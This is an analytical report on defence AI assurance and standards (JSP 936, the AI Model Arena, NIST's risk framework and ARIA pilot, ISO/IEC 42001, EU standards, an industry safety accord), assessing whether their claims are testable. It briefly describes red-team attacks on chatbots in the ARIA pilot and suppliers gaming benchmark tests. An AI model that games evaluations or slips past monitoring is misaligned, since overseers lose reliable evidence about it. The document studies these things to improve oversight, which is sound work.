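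The level of approval depends on residual risk, which the directive defines as the risk that remains if safeguards "are in place and working as intended". This is common practice in risk management and makes sense for deciding whether planned safeguards are sufficient, but as a forecast it leaves out the chance that they fail. A targeting aid might get a moderate rating because an officer reviews every suggestion, even if tired officers approve nearly all of them. When something goes wrong, someone defending the rating can say that it was correct and the review wasn't working as intended.

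The ministry could still check the ratings against later incidents. If systems rated moderate had as many serious incidents as those rated major, the wrong projects would be going to senior officials. Assessors could also rate each system twice, once assuming the safeguards work and once using the safeguards' measured failure rates, to see which rating better predicts incidents.

### The unpublished second part

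Guidance on choosing a rating belongs to Part 2 of the directive. According to the cover note, dated November 2024, the ministry would develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024". In the meantime, the note offered staff preliminary material, including a risk framework and sets of assurance questions.

Part 2 "is not currently available to the general public", though this may change, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated notice on the website for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's science laboratory. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same website, mentions a "Five Question Primer" in an appendix to Part 2, and a growing library of the ethical concerns earlier projects raised and what their teams did about them. The library may not be public either.

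The claim that Part 2 produces consistent ratings is testable, but only by people whom the ministry allows to read it. Staff with access could give the same ten project files to several assessors and compare their ratings. A university researcher couldn't run this test, even with files about imaginary systems, because the researcher doesn't have the instructions that the assessors would follow.

The Defence AI Centre, which helps the ministry adopt AI, published its AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook has checklists, a map of who should supply what evidence at each stage, and templates for "model cards" that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Outsiders can test parts of the handbook, for example by asking two people to fill in a card for the same model and comparing the results. The section on law, ethics and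 governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Cockburn and Farrow examined the requirements in Part 1 to find where organisations would struggle to implement them, and grouped the difficulties into eight areas. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include judging whether evidence and arguments are adequate, managing evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to support it.

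Cockburn and Farrow based their list on a structured interpretation of the directive. This method can show where the directive leaves a team without instructions, as with the "appropriate rate" of monitoring, but not how often real teams get stuck or whether their systems are worse as a result. Two other readers might have found six areas, or ten. Researchers could test the list by giving several project teams the same requirement, asking each to plan how it would comply, and checking whether the plans differ most in the listed areas.

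### What the first year produced

JSP 936 requires each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations to appoint a responsible AI senior officer and provide an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round. Seventeen organisations have nominated an officer, including the Army, the nuclear weapons company AWE and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

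The report covers appointments, structures and training, not outcomes. It doesn't give the number of AI systems in service, how many received each risk rating, whether anyone took a system out of use, or how many incidents occurred. One of its more specific findings is that over half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. That could be valuable, but even a popular course may not change the software.

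This emphasis partly reflects the officers' role. They set up processes and routes for raising concerns, and "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". Their statements therefore concern the organisation, and readers need other evidence to judge whether a particular system works. The officers are also reporting on arrangements they are responsible for, so their statements have the same weakness as the answers in McKinsey's maturity survey. An auditor could correct for this by checking the evidence behind a random sample of statements, but the report includes no results from such checks.

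Two of the report's conclusions are untestable as written, though they sound like findings about quality. The Ministry of Defence concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", and that the way organisations manage AI ethics locally is "appropriate to ethical risks held". It gives no scale for governance or activity and doesn't say what would count as a mismatch. An organisation with few systems and few controls would match, as would one with many of both.

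They are also hard to reconcile with another part of the report, which identifies a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge across all the statements. If organisations lack people who can assess AI, their governance may well not match their activity. The number of qualified assessors per system in service would be a crude measure, but it could at least show a mismatch, and the ministry could track it each year.

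According to the report, JSP 936 lets teams proceed "with greater confidence". The ministry could test whether that confidence is justified by asking teams to forecast how their systems will perform in trials and checking whether teams that follow the directive forecast more accurately.

The ministry calls its own implementation "formative" and describes the report as a snapshot that sets a baseline. A baseline needs figures that can be repeated in next year's report, but this one has hardly any. It ends with a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", which the published version doesn't list.

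The vocabulary isn't settled either. *Laying the Groundwork* defines both "Responsible AI" and assurance, which it describes as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. Two months later, members of the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel still asked for the ministry's updated policy to explain both terms, "to ensure common understanding", according to the panel's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

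### The AI Model Arena

The Ministry of Defence's most testable project so far is the AI Model Arena, a platform that tests suppliers' models on defence tasks. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, and it went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes the testing as an objective "demonstration by doing". The platform can handle up to 100 models at once and assesses their performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*.

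Those four categories correspond mostly to one of JSP 936's five principles, reliability, although the trade press describes the Arena's evaluations as aligned with the directive. A high score wouldn't show that a named person is responsible for the system, that its operators understand it or that it treats groups of people fairly. A supplier who advertised an Arena result as proof of compliance with the whole directive would be claiming too much.

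We don't yet know whether Arena scores predict anything, but the ministry is well placed to find out. In September 2026 the Defence AI Centre invited suppliers to an information session about a contest in AI-enabled swarming, where many machines coordinate with one another. Suppliers who reach the second stage work more closely with military users and with "increasingly representative data", and those who reach the third continue developing their models with the ministry. The first stage therefore presumably tests models on something less like the real task.

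A contest that drops the losers can't show the ministry that it dropped the right models, because nobody tries the rejected ones in the field. Suppose that 100 models enter, 10 go through, and 8 of those work well in field trials. That is a good result if only 20 of the rejected models would have worked. But if 72 of them would have, picking ten models at random would have done as well on average.

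It could test whether the first-stage score helps in choosing suppliers by letting a few randomly chosen losers into the next stage of each contest, without telling the judges which they are. One contest would have too few models to give a clear answer, but the results could be combined across contests. If the losers did as well as the winners over ten contests, the first-stage score would be useless for choosing suppliers. The test would annoy some suppliers and cost some money, but less than building a fleet around the wrong model.

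Suppliers will also adapt to the tests, especially if they can enter repeatedly and see detailed scores. The Centre can limit this by replacing its test data between contests and keeping the new data secret.

### The American toolkit

The US toolkit comes from the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Project teams can use it to evaluate their own AI at any stage of development. The evaluation involves identifying and addressing risks, and comparing the project with the department's ethical principles and with good assurance practice. CDAO wants programme managers, developers, purchasers, lawyers and end users to take part together.

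CDAO claims that the toolkit helps teams assess projects, "ensuring alignment" with the ethical principles. Read literally, this means that completing the toolkit guarantees alignment, so one project that completed it and then violated a principle would refute the claim. Testing this requires someone other than the team to judge whether the project is aligned. If completing the toolkit counts as alignment, the claim is true by definition.

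CDAO also claims that the toolkit gives end users "assurance in their AI products' efficacy". Efficacy could mean that a translation program translates accurately or that a maintenance program predicts engine failures. An ethics and risk assessment doesn't measure either unless it includes a performance test with a threshold. If "assurance" means that users feel assured, the claim is about trust rather than efficacy. CDAO's public description of the toolkit includes no measure of efficacy and no results from projects that have used it, so both claims could be tested, but the description doesn't show that they have been.

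Self-assessment is a reasonable way to start, because the team knows the system best and can fix problems early. But a team with a deadline may answer the toolkit's questions too generously. CDAO could measure this by having a second team complete the toolkit for a sample of projects, using the same records. If the project teams' answers were consistently more favourable, the difference would show how generous they had been. Questions on which the teams disagreed in no consistent direction would need rewriting.

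CDAO promises to update the toolkit continuously as the field advances and users give feedback. Each completed assessment would therefore have to record which version it used, because otherwise someone could always attribute a bad result to an earlier version.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memorandum, announces a review of recommendations from five earlier evaluations, some of which the department had not acted on fully by June 2026. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary title that the defence department has used since September 2025.) One of the five evaluations, from November 2024, examined the effectiveness of CDAO's process for governing and acquiring AI. The open recommendations are evidence about the department's pace, but they don't show whether the toolkit works, since a team can use a good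 checklist in a badly run organisation.

### A defence questionnaire that researchers did test

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) shows that defence researchers can validate an instrument in public. In this questionnaire, users of an automated system rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern understanding, such as whether the user knows the system's limitations. Others concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and whether the user feels comfortable relying on its information.

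Wojton, Porter and colleagues reported the questionnaire's first validation in the *Journal of Social Psychology* in 2020. They gave it to one sample of people with military connections and another of civilians. In both samples, the answers formed the same two groups, understanding and performance, and people's scores predicted their scores on related measures. The validation could have failed to find these two groups. If all nine answers had moved together, as the answers about public services in New Zealand did, separate scores for understanding and performance would have meant little.

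This is evidence of construct validity, but it doesn't establish that people with high scores rely on a system at the right times. TOAST also measures trust rather than trustworthiness, so a crew could give the highest score to a detector that misses a third of all vehicles.

Researchers could, however, use TOAST alongside a performance test to check CDAO's claim about giving users assurance. They would measure each system's error rate, give TOAST to its users, and see whether trust follows accuracy more closely in projects that used the toolkit than in those that didn't. If users in the toolkit projects trusted the least accurate systems as much as the most accurate ones, the toolkit would be giving them confidence without good reason.

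### Secrecy and judgement

Defence ministries have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learned that a British system fails to recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, it would use that netting on its own tanks. A model can also reveal information about its training data, and JSP 936 requires any model developed from classified data to carry at least the same classification. Keeping test questions secret can also improve a test, because suppliers can't train their models on them.

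The Ministry of Defence's directive also says that defence must behave ethically and be seen to do so, with as much transparency as security allows. Where full visibility isn't possible, it recommends finding another way for people to understand the system well enough. It is hard to judge how much information must stay secret. A detector's blind spots need protection, but an adversary who read a form for rating ethical risk would learn roughly what the published principles already reveal. Real examples in the form could reveal more, but an editor could remove them.

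Publishing the form would help suppliers write the answers that assessors want to read, which is a real drawback. But suppliers who work with the ministry can already ask it for access to Part 2, so withholding the form from everyone else mainly excludes people who might find fault with it.

Ministries also need outside testers because a buyer who can't find a system's failures has to rely on the supplier's account of them. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a guest article for the industry body techUK, argues that a country in this position isn't sovereign over its own technology. The article calls for independent verification, which some British companies would like to sell, but its argument holds regardless of that interest. Outside testers can also be government officials. US law gives the Inspector General access to the department's staff and records, and two of the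 five evaluations under follow-up are classified, so the public can read their titles and dates but not their findings. This is much weaker than publication, but it does mean that somebody outside the programme has examined it.

The Ministry of Defence argues for judgement because what counts as good will vary with each use, and a fast-changing battlefield can leave great uncertainty. It says members of its ethics panel wanted the policy to weigh the ethical risks of *not* using AI. A bomb-disposal robot that fails one time in ten may still be far better than sending a person, but a rigid 5% limit on failures would prevent its use.

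A commander who overrides a limit can still leave a checkable record by writing down the limit, the reason for the exception and the failure rate that seems tolerable. After a few dozen exceptions, an auditor with clearance could see whether the exempted systems failed about as often as their commanders expected. If they failed three times as often, the commanders' judgement would need correcting, whatever the merits of each decision.

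Much of the testing can be done without classified information. JSP 936 also applies to language models in personnel software, where the likely harms involve pay, leave and promotion. Several outside teams could rate the same 30 office systems with the Part 2 form and publish how often they agreed. The results might not fully apply to weapons, but a form that produces inconsistent ratings for software that handles leave requests is unlikely to produce more consistent ones for targeting systems.

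For weapons, the ministry could commit to a threshold without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the trial, an auditor with clearance would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the threshold, and would announce only whether the system had passed.

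## Standards bodies: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. That December, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets this standard.

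*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes both documents as process standards. A process standard tells organisations which procedures to follow, whereas an outcome standard sets a target, such as a maximum error rate. Procedures are easier to check, but following them can become box-ticking. Targets let organisations choose their methods, but people can game them. Many standards combine procedures and targets. ISO's technical reports on robustness and bias, for example, concern how a system performs, but Schiff notes that such documents often set no numerical thresholds.

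### From a NIST subcategory to evidence

The NIST framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the risks. Together they contain 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing something the organisation should achieve.

Subcategory 2.6 of Measure concerns safety. It calls for regular safety evaluations, and for a demonstration that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Suppose that a hospital wants to apply it to a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans:

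| What a test needs | What the framework supplies | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | An instruction to identify risks under Map | The program misses a stroke |
| A measure | General advice to cover reliability, robustness, monitoring and response times | Share of confirmed strokes that the program misses |
| A threshold | An instruction, also under Map, to set and document a risk tolerance | 5% |
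| Enough evidence | No minimum | 400 scans of confirmed strokes |
| A consequence | An instruction under Manage to decide whether to go ahead | Above 5%, the hospital does not deploy the program |

If the program misses 8 of the 400 strokes, the rate is 2% and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%, so the evidence supports the hospital's claim. If the hospital uses only 100 scans and the program misses 2, the rate is the same but the interval reaches 7%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. The framework doesn't distinguish between these tests. It would also let the hospital record its tolerance as "low", and no number of missed strokes would clearly exceed that.

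Subcategory 2.6 is therefore untestable as written, but becomes testable once a user fills in the middle rows of the table. NIST leaves the tolerance open on purpose because the framework has to suit every sector. Its roadmap lists guidance on developing "reasonable risk tolerances" as future work, so users currently have to set the tolerance, the most important number, without much help.

The lack of a minimum standard for evidence matters just as much. Srivastava and Sah describe two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it in a randomised rollout and logs every time a doctor overrules it. The other let doctors use it when they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can make a much stronger case for its decision to deploy the system, but both could enter "94%" in the same line of a risk file.

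The subcategories are also loose enough that readers may disagree about what satisfies them. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compares all 72 with the controls in another framework and judges that they meet 47 directly and 25 partly. The comparison began as an AI-assisted draft, which Saxton reviewed the next day. Companies use such comparisons, called crosswalks, to argue that work done for one framework counts towards another. That use makes it worth having a second person sort the same 72 subcategories and calculating kappa to measure agreement.

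### NIST's promise to evaluate its framework

Unusually, the framework has a short section on whether it works. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST commits to future evaluations, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". NIST also encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risk.

The section then lists nine expected benefits. Most are things the framework tells organisations to do, such as improve their processes for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, establish policies on accountability, and decide explicitly whether to deploy a system. An organisation that followed the instructions would have these benefits by definition. Others, such as a better risk culture and greater awareness of trade-offs, might not appear, but NIST provides no measure of them. The list does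 not include reductions in injuries, wrongful rejections or withdrawn systems.

NIST's roadmap still lists the evaluation as future work. NIST names measuring effectiveness as one of its priorities and says it will bring in experts in programme evaluation to "establish methods", but the roadmap reports no results, and NIST's involvement depends partly on resources. NIST is meanwhile revising the framework and, according to the roadmap, will draw on lessons from users. Like the Carnegie Mellon pilots, these lessons can show which passages confuse people but not whether systems became safer. Researchers could compare the old and new versions, but only if organisations record which one they used and how many incidents they had under it.

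### NIST's work on measurement

NIST's evaluation research comes much closer to testable claims than the framework does. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. The agency asked which of the practices were established and which were emerging, but doesn't plan to publish the replies. Some respondents published their own, including Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on how reliably AI agents perform.

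A companion publication, AI 800-3, addresses a confusion between two kinds of accuracy that affects many of the scores companies quote. According to NIST's *New Report*, "the model scored 80%" can refer to benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about generalised accuracy.

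Suppose a model takes a 200-question test, always gives the same answer to a given question, and gets 160 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error, because repeating the test would give the same result. But the 200 questions are only a sample of those the test could have included, so the margin of error on the model's generalised accuracy is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 5.5 percentage points.

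A second model gets 150 right. It succeeds on 15 questions that the first model fails, and fails 25 on which the first succeeds. The first model is better on this test by five percentage points. For similar questions in general, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(25 + 15 − 10²/200)/200, or about six points, so the second model could be just as good. A procurement rule that favors "the more accurate model" would therefore produce a clear winner if accuracy means the score on this test, but not if it means accuracy on similar questions in general.

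NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean, and demonstrates a more precise way of estimating it, a generalised linear mixed model. The simplest version assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The evaluator estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. This often narrows the margin of error, at the price of extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

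NIST estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions using 22 language models and three benchmarks. On one benchmark of hard science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty ratings that the question writers had assigned. A framework that requires models to do well on "expert" questions might therefore not be setting a higher standard. NIST also compared two sets of reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. The models tended to get the same question about a simple data table right or wrong each time, but their answers to the same question about logical fallacies varied more. An assessor could list the table questions that a model can't handle and tell users to avoid them, but would need another way to protect users from the erratic errors on fallacy questions.

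NIST (2026) launched a programme called AITE, in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that the agency keeps sealed, so that the test questions don't end up in models' training data. The first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

NIST also wants to measure what AI enables people to do. In late November, it opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.) Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group, which most assurance claims lack.

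### A field test with three chatbots

NIST's ARIA programme examines whole applications in use. NIST (2024) described the programme's aim as telling organisations whether their systems would be valid, safe or fair "once deployed", a prediction that later events could contradict. In the pilot, NIST (2025) tested chatbots built to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around people's diets, or plan trips. These tasks stand in for more serious ones, so a spoiler, for example, represents confidential information.

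Each chatbot went through scripted prompts, attacks by people trying to make it break its rules, and conversations with ordinary users. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. A chatbot broke its rules if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so one that refused every request would also have broken them.

A verdict can depend heavily on the labelling. Annotators were asked whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Before calibration, which generally means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, or 29% "yes" excluding the many cases they couldn't decide. The calibrated labels were 49 "yes" and 218 "no", or 18% "yes". Calibration may have removed false alarms, or the calibrated labels may cover a different mix of dialogues, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

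NIST combined the labels with users' answers to a questionnaire to give each chatbot a risk score from 0 to 10:

| Chatbot | Scripted prompts | Attacks | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the chatbots with one another because each did a different task. In all three rows, the overall score equals the worst of the chatbot's three results. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a script of eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users' conversations produced a score less than half as high, and averaging the three results would have given 4.16. Taking the worst result is cautious and reasonable for safety, but anyone who sets a pass mark needs to know that the overall score is not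 an average.

The television score also shows why construct validity matters. This chatbot scored 5.00 for risk on ordinary users' questionnaires, but 0 on the question about revealing spoilers. The 5.00 is the median of five answers, and users had found the chatbot unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. NIST counts usefulness as part of validity, so this isn't an error, but a reader who saw only "risk: 5.00" would probably assume that the chatbot revealed spoilers.

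NIST treats the pilot as a first attempt and leaves the calculation of margins of error to later work. It chose which questions would count towards the score only after running the tests, and plans to build that choice into the design in future. It is not yet known whether the scores predict complaints or withdrawals.

Users of the risk framework don't have to adopt any of these methods. The hospital could apply NIST's statistical methods to its missed strokes and produce an excellent test, or ignore those methods and still report that it follows the framework.

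### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which apply and justifies any it leaves out. It also decides which of its activities the certificate covers.

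One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and the criteria for doing so. Suppose that a company sells a CV-screening program and releases 12 updates a year. An audit of this control might go as follows:

1. The company writes a procedure. Before each release, an engineer will compare the program's selection rates for men and women, and a difference of more than ten percentage points will block the release.
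2. The auditor reads the procedure and confirms that it covers what the standard requires.
3. The auditor visits, picks three of the year's 12 releases, asks for the test reports and interviews the engineer.
4. If a report is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, which the company must correct. If all three are there and the engineer followed the procedure, the company passes on this control.

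The auditor doesn't run the program. The certificate means a company does what it has said it will do. If the reports show a gap of nine points, the company passes because it chose ten as its limit. A competitor with a limit of two points and a gap of three might get a nonconformity for releasing its program anyway, even though the program treats women more equally.

Even that conclusion is based on a sample of three releases. If the engineer had skipped the test for two of the 12 releases, the chance that the auditor would have picked neither is (10 × 9 × 8)/(12 × 11 × 10), or 55%. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year, so a customer may be using a version of the program created after the auditor's last visit.

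Even a good audit leaves these limits on what the certificate means. A reader can usually take "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" to mean that the organisation had a working management system when the auditor looked, but not that a particular program is safe, because the auditor never tested that.

### What older certificates predict

A company with orderly procedures may still produce better AI on average. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for multi-year studies of many certified organisations, but researchers have compared companies certified under older standards of the same type with uncertified ones.

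*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that hadn't, almost 1,000 in all. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. This comparison is far better evidence than a survey of satisfied managers, but a company's survival and sales don't show that its products are good.

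In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental standard, using data on over 3,000 American facilities with major air emissions. Certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after the analysis controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record.

A workplace safety standard is the closest parallel, because researchers measured the harm it is supposed to prevent. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, linked certificates for OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, to US government injury records. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

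Studies of ISO/IEC 27001, which should be the best guide to AI because it also concerns software, have tended to measure profits instead of breaches. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found that certification had no significant effect on companies' financial performance, whereas Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022) found gains in profitability and productivity, but neither result shows whether certified companies lose less data.

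All these researchers had to deal with the fact that better companies choose to get certified. Suppose certified companies went from 8 incidents a year per 100 AI systems before certification to 6 after it, while uncertified companies went from 14 to 12 over the same period. Both groups improved by 2, so certification made no difference, but comparing only the later figures would suggest that it halved the rate. Matching and before-and-after comparisons remove much of this problem but not all of it, because a new chief executive might bring in both the certificate and better engineers in the same year.

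Selection matters less to a buyer who only wants to compare suppliers, as long as careless suppliers don't get certified. Once large customers require a certificate, careless suppliers will get one too, and buyers will learn less from it. Results from the early years of a standard, when certification is voluntary, may therefore not hold later.

The older studies apply only partly to AI. Management systems are good at preventing forgotten steps, which cause some AI failures, such as a release that nobody tested or a faulty model that nobody had the authority to switch off. These systems are less likely to prevent failures that nobody foresaw, such as a new way to manipulate a chatbot. A factory also changes more slowly than a program with monthly updates. A modest reduction in AI incidents is plausible, but the 20% figure for workplace injuries isn't an estimate for AI.

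Measuring certification's effect on incidents would take a large study. If 10% of AI systems have an incident each year and certification cuts that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. American injury researchers can use the logs that employers keep under common legal definitions, but there are no equivalent logs of AI incidents, as the gap between EY's 99% and McKinsey's 8% showed.

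### The European standards

Standards have more legal force in Europe. Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised in this sense when the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will review the text against the Act before listing it.

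The Commission asked the European standards committees CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the committees missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force in July, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

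EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards are still in development. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging went out for comment in May 2026. The standards catalogue lists forecast publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and May 2027 for the logging standard.

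EN 18286 is another process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard applies to the provider's organisation, so conforming to it gives the provider evidence for Article 17 but not for the separate requirement that its system be accurate.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, which makes it possible to check whether a system meets them. But the Act doesn't set the numbers. It requires only that thresholds be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, so a provider could choose a lenient one.

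The unfinished standards could narrow that choice. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is intended to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. If the final version specifies, for example, which attacks an assessor must attempt and how many may succeed, two assessors should reach the same result. If it only requires protection to be "adequate", assessors will still have to decide for themselves what that means.

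### Consensus and its costs

Standard-setters have a good case for working this way. No single threshold would suit every sector, and legislators can't settle every technical detail. Schiff cites an analysis which found that over 99% of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. Somebody has to turn "appropriate accuracy" into instructions for engineers, and a committee that includes rival companies, regulators and consumer groups is less likely than a single consultancy to favour one vendor.

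CEN and CENELEC add that harmonised standards create legal certainty. Without a common list, inspectors in 27 countries might each ask a company for different documents.

Consensus is nevertheless a form of expert endorsement, which is weak evidence that a procedure works. Time pressure has also strained consensus in Europe. In October 2025, the committees decided that a draft with a positive result at the public enquiry stage could skip the final vote, with comments held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Even so, an untestable clause that someone finds during the enquiry may be published unchanged. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around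 development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written. Schiff worries more broadly that delegation moves decisions from accountable legislators to "relatively opaque" technical bodies.

The need for a common baseline can justify publishing a standard before the evidence is complete, but the standard should still be tested afterwards. The AI Act's staggered dates offer a rare opportunity for this because hiring systems come under the rules eight months before AI in regulated products. If authorities began recording incidents for both now, under one definition, researchers could see whether the incident rate for hiring systems changes when their rules start, while the rate for AI in regulated products doesn't. Eight months is short and the two kinds of system differ, but this comparison won't be possible once the rules cover both.

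### Verdicts on the standards

| Publisher | Claim | Verdict | Evidence, or the test still to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Users of the risk framework will have better processes for managing risk | Untestable as written | "Better" has no measure, and the framework itself prescribes the processes |
| NIST | The framework makes AI systems more trustworthy | Testable but untested, going by NIST's own roadmap | Have teams adopt it in random order, and compare error and withdrawal rates |
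| NIST | Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark but not on similar questions in general | Supported | Follows from the statistics, and NIST's data on 22 models include such pairs |
| NIST | ARIA shows whether systems will be safe once deployed | Testable but untested | Score applications before release, then count failures in use |
| ISO and IEC | A certified organisation has the management processes that the standard requires | Testable for each certificate | Have a second auditor examine a larger sample of records |
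| Some sellers and buyers | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means that an AI system is safe | Contradicted, as a reading of the standard | An organisation can pass without the auditor testing any system |
| Supporters of certification | Organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer AI incidents | Testable but untested | Compare changes in incident rates with those of matched organisations; a workplace safety standard passed a similar test |
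| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286 "changes everything" | Untestable as written | State what will change, by how much and by when |
| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286 gives companies a clearer route to showing that they comply | Testable but untested | Give inspectors from several countries the same files, with and without the standard, and compare how often they agree |

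## Certificates and outside audits of AI developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

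An outside audit adds little if nobody can detect a bad one. A reader assessing the accord, or the certificates and methods its auditors might use, should ask whether an audit opinion could later be shown to be wrong, who could show it, and what the auditor would lose if it were.

### What the accord asks auditors to check

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the one-sentence clause on outside audits as requiring an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

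| | What the accord provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | An "auditor or evaluator" | What training or experience either needs |
| Independence | The word "independent" | Whether a firm that helped design the controls may audit them |
| Scope | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways | Which models to examine, and how thoroughly |
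| Criteria | Controls operate "as intended" | What a company has to intend |
| Reporting | Reports go to the board committee | Whether anyone else sees them |

The most important gap is in the criteria. If a company never wrote down which requests a filter should block, its auditor can't conclude that the filter failed. If the company did write this down, it may have set a low standard that a weak filter can pass, just as a weak procedure can pass under ISO/IEC 42001. An opinion that controls operate "as intended" is therefore untestable until the company records what it intended.

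On 3 December, AI developers agreed with the White House to hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they need. This does no harm if the auditors wait for the standards before they start testing, but an auditor who starts earlier could help write the standards and then judge the company by them. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

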